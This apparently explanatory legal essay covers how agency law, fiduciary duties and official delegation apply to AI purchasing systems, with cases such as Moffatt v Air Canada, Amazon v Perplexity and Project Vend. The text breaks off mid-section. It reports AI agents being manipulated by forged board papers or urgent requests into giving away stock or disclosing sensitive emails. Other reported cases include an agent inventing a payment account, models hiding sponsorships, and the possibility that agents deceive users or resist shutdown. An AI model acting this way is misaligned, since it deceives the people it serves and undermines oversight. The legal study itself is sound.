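This wording names the party that owes the money and gives the supplier notice of the ceiling, which matters if they later argue about authority. Repeating the tender quantity makes it harder for the supplier to claim it didn't notice a mistake. The head of purchasing is listed only as a contact, because putting her scanned signature on an order she had never seen would falsely imply that someone had checked it.

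Since few legislatures have a rule for unexpected output, the office should write one into its contract with each approved supplier. The contract could attribute any order with the city's seal to the city and require the supplier to query any quantity above the tender before making the goods. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

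The office should put its rule in the contract, not on a web page. A month before the disputed trades, Quoine had posted a statement on its website saying it could cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had never told its users that the statement changed the terms.

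## Letting an AI system act as agent for a principal

A supply contract can attribute every sealed order to the city, but only for suppliers that have signed it. For everyone else, courts need a general rule about when one party's act binds another, and in commerce that rule usually comes from agency law.

### How an agent binds a principal

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the American rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Courts don't have to follow a restatement, but they often do. Section 1.01 describes a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents. Control here means the right to give instructions, so a head of purchasing still controls her buyers while she is on holiday.

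The agent then needs authority for the particular act. Under Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, an agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. A buyer whose boss tells him to order wooden desks for a new school has express authority to order them. He also has implied authority to do whatever the job ordinarily requires, such as agreeing on a delivery date. Implied authority fills gaps in an instruction but can't override it, so he may not order steel desks instead, even if they are cheaper.

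Apparent authority requires the outsider to believe reasonably that the agent has authority, based on something the principal said or did. If the city moves the buyer to the parks department but leaves his name on its list of purchasing contacts, a furniture maker that relies on the list can hold the city to his order. The buyer's own assurance that he is still in the job would not be enough.

Under the doctrine of estoppel, a city that never gave any such impression can still be liable if it knew that someone was placing orders in its name and did nothing to warn suppliers, and a supplier lost money as a result.

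Finally, a principal can ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards. The city might do this by accepting the desks in writing or by putting them in classrooms. It must know the important facts at the time, and it must accept the whole transaction or none of it.

### Why a computer program does not qualify

These rules assume that the agent is a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) cites the list in section 1.04(5), which covers individuals, organisations, governments and any other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. The official comments to section 1.04 expressly exclude computer programs as principals or agents: "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected, the consequences for the user are the same as with any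 other faulty instrument.

The words "at present" allow a different answer later, but redefining "person" would not remove every difficulty. An agent has to consent, and a program that prints "I agree" may not be consenting to anything. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt observes that researchers have no settled way to find out what an AI agent knows. A court could avoid this problem by asking how a reasonable reader would have understood the instructions. Apparent authority is easier to adapt because it depends on the supplier's belief and the city's conduct.

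### Legal agent or tool

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law should treat some software as a legal agent. If software is only a tool, everything it does counts as its user's own act, including making contracts the user could not have foreseen. Agency law would let a court ask whether a contract was within the software's authority. It would also protect outsiders who reasonably relied on the software and let courts treat information the software held as known to its user.

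Chopra and White answered the objections about personhood and consent by citing Roman law, under which a slave could bind the owner without being a legal person or agreeing to the appointment. The *peculium*, the slave's trading fund, usually capped what the owner owed. But if the owner put the slave in charge of a shop, the owner owed the full price of anything the slave bought for it.

A shop's owner could avoid this uncapped liability by posting a notice telling people not to deal with the slave. The jurist Ulpian said the notice should be in plain letters, in front of the shop, and in a language local people could read. If rain had washed the letters away, the owner was liable. Only the rules about debt and notice are a useful precedent for software, since the slaves were people and the law wronged them.

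Much depends on whether the system is treated as an agent or a tool. Suppose the city tells its purchasing system to buy only lamps with a five-year guarantee, and the system orders 200 lamps with a two-year guarantee. The price is within the system's spending limit, and the city has paid for similar orders before.

| What happened | If the system is a legal agent | If the system is a tool |
|---|---|---|
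| The supplier knew nothing of the instruction | The city is bound, through apparent authority | The city is bound, because the order is its own |
| The supplier's manager had read the instruction | The city is not bound, because the manager couldn't reasonably believe the system had authority | The city is bound unless the law of mistake releases it |
| Only the supplier's own AI system had processed the instruction | A court may treat the supplier as knowing it, and release the city | The city has a weaker case, since no person at the supplier knew |
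| The city learned of the short guarantee and used the lamps anyway | The city is bound, through ratification | The city is bound |

The label makes no difference in the first and last rows, which describe most ordinary disputes. The second and third rows matter more as suppliers automate their sales. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges had to determine what a programmer knew, which a court would not need to do under the agency approach.

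It would also leave some suppliers worse off, because a program has no assets they could claim against if the city is not held to the contract. Chopra and White's approach is therefore fair to suppliers only if they can see the limits on the software's authority before they deliver.

### Why the usual controls work less well

Principals control human agents by rewarding, watching and penalising them. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University, thinks all three work less well on AI agents.

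A city could motivate a human buyer by promising a share of any savings. The same promise wouldn't motivate an AI purchasing system unless someone had designed it to value money. That would be a mistake, because a system with its own money to gain could favour itself over the city, which is the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt also thinks rewards address the wrong fault, since AI agents often do harm because they can't do the task, rather than through the disloyalty often seen in human agents. That contrast may fade as AI agents become more competent, and Kolt cites evidence that some already deceive their users.

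An AI agent is hard to monitor because it works quickly and in large volumes. A head of purchasing can read ten orders a day but not ten thousand. It also makes little sense to rely on people to check a system that the office bought because it outperforms them. A second AI system could do the checking, but it might have the same weaknesses as the first. If both read the price of a four-chair pack as the price of one chair, the second would miss the error.

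Penalties have little effect on an AI agent because, by default, it doesn't value money, freedom or reputation. The principal can still end the relationship. But switching off a system may be expensive once other work depends on it, and a sufficiently capable system might resist shutdown.

The purchasing role avoids some of these problems. The office can check prices and quantities against the schools' requests afterward, and if it switches the system off, its staff can place orders by hand. It can also reward or penalize the software company, which does care about money and reputation.

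Kolt also sees a problem with AI agents that create other AI agents to help them. In law, an agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes the principal agrees, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. If a purchasing system passed an order to a second program, the office might not know which of them had chosen the supplier. The written grant of authority should therefore include the ban on passing the system's powers to other software.

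### Incomplete instructions and the other party

Instructions never cover everything. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares implied authority with the computer science problem of an incomplete objective, which leaves out some of what the user wants. In one example, you ask a messenger to send a document by 10 a.m. the next day for up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the postal service $75. Given recent problems with the mail, the messenger would probably be within his authority to choose UPS, but if he spent $150, he might have to pay the extra $50 himself.

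That last rule gives a human messenger a personal reason to respect the limit. Software can't pay the $50, so the office has to enforce a spending limit in the ordering program, outside the AI model.

Unstated limits are harder to enforce. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Someone who asks for eggs usually expects a sensible price, but during a bird flu outbreak it isn't obvious whether they would prefer expensive eggs or none. A human assistant would probably call to check. An office can get a similar result by requiring the system to ask whenever a price is, say, 20 per cent above the last one paid.

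Riedl and Desai's more original point is that agency law also protects the third party, in this case the seller, while computer scientists usually study the relationship between an AI agent and its user. A seller needs to know who the principal is to decide whether to give credit or do business at all. When a human agent conceals the principal, the seller can usually hold the agent to the contract, but a seller that unknowingly deals with software can't hold the software to it. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai would add loyalty and disclosure of the principal to those aims. Disclosure is a good start, but a fraudster's program can also claim to be buying for the city, so the supplier needs a way to check.

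### What courts and tribunals have decided

The outcomes of the three best-known disputes all depended on which person or company was responsible for what software did. None of the rulings treated the software as a legal agent.

#### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. According to another page on the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

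The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

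The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had authority to change a fare. The tribunal's small-claims decisions don't bind other courts, and no higher court appears to have reviewed this one. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. This is the most useful point for a purchasing office, because a city that lets its system promise one thing and publishes the limit elsewhere could lose for the same reason.

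#### *Mobley v Workday*

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday's software, and every company rejected him, often within minutes. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, in February 2023. He argued that Workday was the employers' "agent" under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

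In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed that theory to go forward. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the judge found it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The judge rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

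The agent in this theory is Workday, a company rather than a program, so the ruling doesn't conflict with the Restatement's comment on programs. Under the ruling, a firm that sells screening software may not be able to claim that it only supplies a tool if it makes decisions for its customers. A losing bidder could make a similar argument against the firm behind the purchasing system, depending on how the relevant law defines an agent.

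In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants nationwide to join the age claim. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over policies that merely have an unequal effect, according to HR Dive. The plaintiffs had meanwhile asked to add three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that the court granted Workday's motion to dismiss only in part. By December 2026 there was no sign of a trial, so nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

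#### *Amazon v Perplexity*

The third dispute concerns whether a user's permission is enough for an AI agent to access another company's website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, browse products and start a purchase. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

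Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v Power Ventures* (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that a website could block a third party even when users had willingly given that party their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this ruling to AI agents before Amazon's case. The trial judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

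The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence so far, they concluded that users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon, through their own computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary users to criminal charges (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

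The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort. They also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that a software company that does more of the work itself might become the one gaining access. He also wonders whether Amazon could now sue the users.

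On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon then shifted to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, and that it had begun blocking Meta's Muse assistant the evening before. One of Amazon's objections is that Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses, which is Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem from the seller's side. There is no sign of a ruling on the amended complaint by December.

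For now, in the western states, a user's permission probably protects the maker of a similar browser assistant from liability under the federal hacking law, but it doesn't release the user from a contract with the website. Before sending its system to compare prices on a supplier's site, a city should therefore read the site's terms or ask the supplier.

### AI agents running shops

Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs tested an AI agent as a shopkeeper in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

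Claudius began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 per cent of its customers. It also told customers to send money to a payment account it had invented, and once promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

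In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better software largely ended the weeks of losses. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to approve spending. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price before someone pointed out that a 1958 American law prohibits such contracts. It offered one person work as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

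Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested another version in their newsroom. One gave Claudius forged board papers saying the directors had suspended the AI chief executive's power to approve spending. The two agents accepted the papers and began giving away the stock, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

In 2026 Andon Labs went further with Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company took out a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna a $100,000 budget to run the business. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, but it didn't tell every applicant that it was an AI. Andon Labs remained the formal employer, so the workers could claim their wages from a legal person.

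The models in Project Vend were much weaker than those a city could buy in December 2026, so the pricing mistakes may be weak evidence about current systems. The forged board papers are more worrying for a purchasing office. A better model might notice a clumsy forgery, but commercial skill won't help it determine whether a convincing document came from the board. The office should accept a change to the system's authority only through a channel it can verify, and a message in the system's inbox doesn't qualify. Andon Market also shows a sensible division of work, in which the AI agent can choose a worker or a product while a company makes the legal commitment.

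### An order for $9,000

Suppose an American city uses the same purchasing system and limits it to $7,000 an order, having worked out how large a mistake the city can afford. A check in the software fails, and the system orders 60 desks at $150 each, for a total of $9,000.

If a court treated the system as a legal agent, it would find no actual authority, because the limit was express and implied authority couldn't extend it. Authority for an order of $6,900 in desks plus $200 for delivery would be less clear if nobody had said whether the limit included delivery.

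Apparent authority would depend on what the supplier could see:

- **Only the city's seal and a record of past orders.** If the city had paid for an $8,500 order in March without comment, the supplier could reasonably believe that $9,000 was acceptable.
- **A limit printed on the order.** The supplier couldn't reasonably believe that the system had authority to exceed it.
- **A limit on a web page the supplier had never seen.** The supplier would have a good argument that the page made no difference, especially if earlier orders had ignored it.

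The first case is harder if the buyer is a public body. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local agent told farmers that their wheat was covered, although a regulation excluded it. The Supreme Court held that anyone dealing with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. Many state courts apply similar rules to cities, so the supplier might lose even though its belief was reasonable. A private company that placed the same order would probably be bound.

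If a court treated the system as a tool, the $7,000 limit would be a setting in the city's own equipment. The order would be the city's, and to avoid it the city would have to rely on the law of mistake or a legal restriction on its spending powers.

Under either approach, the city's conduct after delivery could determine whether it is bound by the order. If the head of purchasing learned of the excess and had the desks put into classrooms, the city would normally owe $9,000. Unless the supplier agreed, the city couldn't keep 46 desks for $6,900 and return the other 14. If the city wants to reject the order, it should tell the supplier at once and leave the desks in their boxes.

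### A machine-readable grant of authority

The city could avoid most of this argument by sending the limit with the order in a form that the supplier's software can check. Companies have begun building such systems for shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a user has allowed an AI agent to buy.

For the purchasing office, the grant could be a small signed file containing these terms:

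| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The city, which owes the price |
| Holder | The purchasing post, and the software version now filling it |
| Goods | School and office furniture |
| Limit | $7,000 an order, including tax and delivery |
| Larger orders | Valid only with the head of purchasing's digital signature |
| Passing on authority | Not allowed |
| Expiry | Midnight today, with a new file each working day |

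When the $9,000 order arrives, the supplier's software checks it in four steps:

1. It confirms that the city signed the file and that nobody has altered it.
2. It checks that the grant hasn't expired and that the city hasn't withdrawn it.
3. It compares the order with the permitted goods and the limit.
4. It finds that the total is $2,000 too high, holds the order, and asks the head of purchasing to approve it.

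If she signs, her authority binds the city. If she doesn't, the supplier has little to lose because it hasn't built or delivered any desks. A supplier that delivered without checking would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the system had authority. The result would be much the same if a court called the system a tool, because the supplier would have known, or could easily have known, that the city did not intend to buy on those terms.

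The file would also bind the city to its own mistakes. If the office lowered the limit from $10,000 to $7,000 but forgot to replace the file, a supplier that checked it would have good reason to think a $9,000 order was authorised. The *Merrill* rule might still protect the city, so its supply contracts should state that the file prevails over any private instruction. Short expiry dates would limit how long a supplier could rely on an old copy. The contracts should also state what happens when the city's checking service is down. Ulpian's rule about the rain-washed notice suggests that the city, as owner of the notice, should bear that risk, but telling suppliers to wait would be simpler.

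Small suppliers may not have software that can read the file, so the order should also state the limit in ordinary words. The check covers only what the city wrote in the file. A $6,900 order for 46 desks would pass all four steps if that price included tax and delivery, even if the desks were too low for the pupils.

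## Giving an AI system a fiduciary post

A purchasing office can set a limit of $7,000 an order, but nobody can specify in advance everything a trustee or company director should do, so the law holds them to broad fiduciary duties. Suppose the city and two neighbouring towns set up a company to buy school furniture together, and someone proposes giving the purchasing system a seat on its board. As a director, the system would help decide whether to borrow money, dismiss the manager or sue a supplier.

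### Loyalty, care and what enforces them

The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the other person's interests first. A director of the furniture company who secretly owned a chair factory would breach this duty by steering contracts to the factory, even if its chairs were good. The duty of care concerns how a fiduciary reaches a decision. In Delaware, where about two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated, directors must inform themselves of all the important information reasonably available before deciding, as Mojica explains in *AI In The C-Suite*. If they do this and act in good faith, judges generally won't second-guess a decision that turns out badly.

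People have several reasons to respect these duties, but Kolt's doubts about penalising AI agents apply to each of them when the fiduciary is a system that owns nothing:

- **Personal liability.** A disloyal fiduciary may have to pay compensation and hand over any secret profit. If a supplier paid for favourable treatment from the system, the money would probably go to the software company, so the furniture company would need a claim against that firm.
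- **Removal.** Switching the system off stops further harm but may not deter it beforehand.
- **Reputation.** A dishonest trustee loses clients. With software, the seller loses them, and it can rename the product. On the other hand, copies of the same software often share the same faults, so another city's bad experience is unusually useful evidence.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that developers have to build into AI systems the caution that these incentives give people. An earlier version, *Agents Aren't Agents*, describes a seller who asks an estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained. A human agent might refuse for fear of losing their licence, while an AI system with good safeguards would refuse because of how its developer built it.

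### Solum's AI trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) imagined an AI system gradually taking over the work of a trustee. In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who holds it for a beneficiary. Solum treated this case separately from an AI's claim to constitutional rights. Whether an AI could be a trustee depended mainly on its competence, while the claim to rights raised questions about consciousness and will.

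At stage one, a program helps a human trustee run many simple trusts. It buys shares, pays beneficiaries, files tax returns and changes the payments when a beneficiary dies. The human makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program follows the terms of each trust.

At stage two, programs invest better than people. Settlors start requiring trustees to follow the program's advice, because trusts do worse when a human overrides it. One person can now run thousands of trusts, mostly by signing documents the program has prepared. When a beneficiary sends a letter threatening to sue, the program recognises it, reports on the trust and drafts a letter to the lawyers.

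At stage three, a settlor names the program itself as trustee. This saves the human's fee and removes the risk that a human will steal the money or override good advice. Solum assumed that a company would still own the program. American law already let companies and governments serve as trustees, so a trustee didn't have to be human, although humans run both.

#### The responsibility objection

Critics could object that a program can't compensate anyone or be punished. Solum replied that insurance could cover careless mistakes, perhaps more cheaply than for a human trustee. Insurers might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. But he thought this hardly mattered if the purpose of punishment is to deter theft, because the program he imagined was incapable of stealing.

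He found the objection harder to answer on other theories of punishment. A program doesn't seem to deserve punishment, and punishing it would teach other trustees nothing about their responsibilities. He noted that companies raise some of the same difficulties, but the law still holds them criminally liable.

#### The judgement objection

Critics could also object that following rules, however elaborate, isn't the same as using judgement. Solum considered three kinds of decision:

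- **Changed circumstances.** A settlor tells the trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then a revolution makes them worthless. Solum pictured a program happily buying more of them at bargain prices.
- **Fairness.** A widow receives the income from a trust for life, and her children will get the capital when she dies. If she unexpectedly needs more money, paying her more may leave less for them.
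- **Lawsuits.** A trustee has to decide when to settle and whether the lawyers are doing unnecessary work.

Settlors could avoid many of these decisions, for example by choosing trusts with one beneficiary or having a human take over during a lawsuit. Solum added that human trustees often handle lawsuits badly too.

However, he found that the law had no category for limited-purpose trustees. Anyone eligible to run the simplest trust was also eligible to run the most complex one, so an AI trustee would need general competence. Legislators could create a limited category, but he thought they should exclude any AI that would leave a trust without a decision-maker in an unexpected lawsuit.

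Another objection was that a human standing by to take over would be the real trustee. Solum compared this with a settlor who appoints a friend as trustee and agrees to replace her with a lawyer if anyone sues. If nobody sues, it would be odd to say that the lawyer, who never heard of the trust, had been running it all along.

### What has changed since 1992

Better AI has greatly weakened the judgement objection. A current language model with access to the news can recognise that a government has defaulted on its bonds. It can also set out the competing claims of the widow and her children.

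The remaining doubt is whether an AI system would act consistently. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of 14 leading AI agents by Rabanser and colleagues, who found that 18 months of gains in accuracy had not brought matching gains in reliability. An agent that solved a task once might fail at it on the next attempt. Newer models may do better, but a trustee who treats a beneficiary fairly one month and unfairly the next is a bad trustee, even if their average performance is good.

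The same progress has made the responsibility objection harder to answer, because Solum's reply assumed a program that couldn't steal. In a footnote, he acknowledged that a more intelligent program might commit a crime on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information from other AI systems. An agent that can move money can also send it to the wrong person by mistake, because a fraudster deceived it or in pursuit of a goal of its own.

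His point about insurance has held up better. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, by Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, reports that the insurer Munich Re has advertised a performance guarantee for companies that provide AI. However, the insurer's customer is the provider, not the AI system.

### Board seats reserved for people

The law bars AI systems from many company boards, however competent they are. Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a natural person (a human being), and so must every board member of a German stock corporation. A British company may have another company as a director, but at least one director must be human. Recognising an AI system as a legal person would therefore not make it eligible in Delaware or Germany.

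The law is less strict about other kinds of business. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, points out in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that many American states allow limited liability companies without human fiduciaries. When such a company's AI causes harm, he would have courts look through the company to the human investors and managers behind it.

A Delaware board can take advice from an AI system, but it can't delegate its central decisions. In *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could rely on a report in good faith but not blindly, and that these directors had not properly informed themselves.

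In *Grimes v Donald* (1996), a shareholder argued that a board had given up its powers by promising its chief executive a large payment if it interfered unreasonably with his management. The court disagreed because the board could still overrule him, though it might have to pay.

By the same reasoning, the furniture company's directors would still be making the decision themselves if they read the system's recommendation, questioned it and remained free to reject it. They would probably be handing the decision over if they bound themselves to accept every recommendation. The case is harder when a board could say no but lacks the time or knowledge to do so. A Delaware director also can't vote by proxy, so she couldn't appoint the system to vote in her place.

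### Whether section 141(e) covers AI output

Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects good-faith reliance on advice from "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the person is an expert on the matter.

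Mojica argues that AI output falls outside the section because an AI system is not a person, an officer or an employee. All the cases so far have involved information that people produced.

This argument is strong if a director asks a chatbot whether to buy a factory and acts on the answer. It is weaker if the chief financial officer uses AI to prepare a report, checks it and presents it, because the information then comes from an officer. A log of past orders might count as a company record even if software keeps it, but a forecast of next year's chair prices is less clearly a record.

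Irvin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Companies usually promise to cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith, and that promise could expressly include reliance on information that officers prepared with AI. This would help a director pay for a defence, but it wouldn't extend the statute.

A director whom section 141(e) doesn't protect isn't automatically liable. A shareholder still has to prove a breach, and claims of poor oversight usually fail unless the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or deliberately ignored warnings from the one they had. Mojica thinks this may be too lenient. If a company's software flagged only 40 per cent of illegal payments, the directors might escape liability because they had some kind of system. Irvin and colleagues see the opposite risk, because a court might decide that software nobody understands doesn't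 count as a reporting system.

Strine's more practical advice is that directors should see important software at work and use AI to test their own preliminary decisions. A bank's board, for example, should look at its loan system from both the loan officer's and the customer's side. The furniture company's directors could do both by giving the system an old tender whose outcome they know and comparing its reasons with theirs.

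### AI systems that have joined boards

Companies have announced several AI board members, but an announcement doesn't give a system a legal vote. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). SKAI is software that analyses the fund's rules and its board decisions since 2008. It was to vote on strategy, finance and governance, Marabai reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). It first took part in a board meeting later that month, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

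The legal effect of that vote is doubtful. Kazakhstan's 2003 law on joint-stock companies reserved board seats for natural persons, and the fund's announcement cites no exception. The announcement also calls SKAI a "tool". A special rule for the fund might still allow the vote, but none appears to have been published.

Fergana News counted seven board members, including SKAI, and quoted the media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko's view that people would make the decisions because SKAI had only one vote. One vote can still matter, because if SKAI and three people approved a loan by four votes to three, and a court later struck out SKAI's vote, the result would be a tie. Polovinko also pointed out that people would write SKAI's instructions and keep them secret. Whoever wrote them might in effect gain an extra vote.

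It isn't clear which software holds the seat. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* uses the name SKAI for a set of AI tools that the fund is developing for its whole group of companies.

On 11 November 2026 officers detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. Zhakupov had praised SKAI at its launch as a way for people and technology to make decisions together. Smolina (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that by December Kazakhstan was moving to overhaul the fund. The arrest doesn't show that SKAI failed, since the alleged offence may never have come before the board.

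The Abu Dhabi company IHC made a more modest appointment in 2024. Its AI system, Aiden Insight, is a non-voting board observer, according to Fergana News. A later version supplies live news, financial indicators and analysis of the company's assets. Because the system has no vote, IHC can use this information without raising doubts about whether board decisions are valid.

Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed a program called VITAL to its board in 2014. Fergana News says VITAL could vote on investments alongside the other members. Hong Kong law allows some companies to serve as directors, but VITAL was neither a company nor a human. Its "vote" was therefore more likely an agreement among the human members to count its recommendation than a director's vote in law.

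### Divided loyalty

A fiduciary needs to know whom to be loyal to, and may serve several principals only if they all give informed consent. An AI agent takes direction from many sources. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds standing instructions, and outside tools supply information. Cheong and colleagues argue that, as a result, users can't see the other instructions their agent has been given.

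Some of those instructions may serve the provider's commercial interests. Cheong and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2026), who tested 23 models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Some models also hid the sponsorship or promoted payday loans when they had standing instructions to do so.

Users may be able to correct part of this. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four experiments on sponsored recommendations with 12 models. A user request of about thirty word fragments removed the effect in every model, but it didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The furniture company should use such requests when it compares suppliers, but they are a poor basis for trusting a director, who is supposed to be loyal without a reminder.

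The influence can also come from outside the model. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents. So even if the purchasing system's developer is honest, the system might use a price-comparison tool that favours advertisers.

Outsiders may be able to take control of an AI agent simply by asking. In another study that Cheong and colleagues cite, Shapira and colleagues (2026) found that an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent.

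Human directors also have divided loyalties, which boards manage through disclosure and by excluding a director from some decisions. For an AI system, the software company's declaration about supplier commissions should also cover the company's other commercial partners, the system's standing instructions and the tools the system uses.

An AI fiduciary can follow some of its provider's instructions and remain loyal. For example, the provider can forbid it to help with fraud, since a fiduciary has no duty to follow unlawful orders. But a hidden preference for suppliers that pay commission would be disloyal.

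### How automated investment advice handles it

American investment advisers have used software to manage clients' money for years without treating the software as the fiduciary. A "robo-adviser" asks clients about their goals and tolerance for risk, then chooses and adjusts their investments. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the registered firm owes clients duties of loyalty and care.

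The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforced those duties against three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab in 2022. Their robo-adviser kept part of each client's money in cash. Schwab's own analysis had shown that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions, but its bank profited by lending out that cash. The SEC found that the subsidiaries had misled clients, and the subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

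The conflict of interest in that case was the firm's, since the software had no loyalties of its own, and the firm had the money to pay. Cheong and colleagues see the 1940 Act as a possible model for AI agents because it allocates duties among advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' assets. The model works only if the law makes such duties hard to avoid. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that in most other fields a provider can use its terms of service to disclaim much of its responsibility.

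### The choices open to an institution

An institution can use an AI system in or around a fiduciary post in four ways.

| Choice | What the system does | Who owes the fiduciary duties |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Prepares papers and answers questions | The directors or trustees who decide |
| Observer | Receives the board's papers and comments at meetings, without a vote | The directors, who must also keep the papers confidential |
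| Voter under a human's responsibility | Recommends a vote, which a named director casts or rejects | That director |
| Sole holder of the post | Makes the decisions itself | Nobody, unless the law assigns the duties to a person |

The furniture company should start by making the system an adviser. As an observer, the system could catch an error during a meeting, but the company would first have to check who could read the confidential papers the system received.

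Calling the system a voter adds little except confusion, because only the human director's vote counts. If the company wants the arrangement anyway, the director should write down her view before she sees the system's recommendation, and record why if she changes her mind. After a year, the company could check whether she ever disagreed with the system.

An AI system can't be the sole director where directors must be human. The settlor of a simple trust can get most of the benefit of Solum's third stage by appointing a trust company that runs the software and owes the duties itself. If legislators ever allow an AI system to hold a fiduciary post alone, they should require insurance and a named human successor who has agreed in advance to take over.

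## Delegating official decisions to an AI system

A company can largely choose how it buys furniture, but a city that awards a tender is using a power the law gave it as a public body. Whoever holds such a power normally has to use it personally. An official may take advice from an AI system, as a company director may, but can't let the system decide unless the law allows it.

### The rule against passing on official powers

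The rule keeps decisions with the people who have to answer for them. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a board with the power to discipline dock workers had let a port manager suspend some of them. The English Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because the law had given that power to the board.

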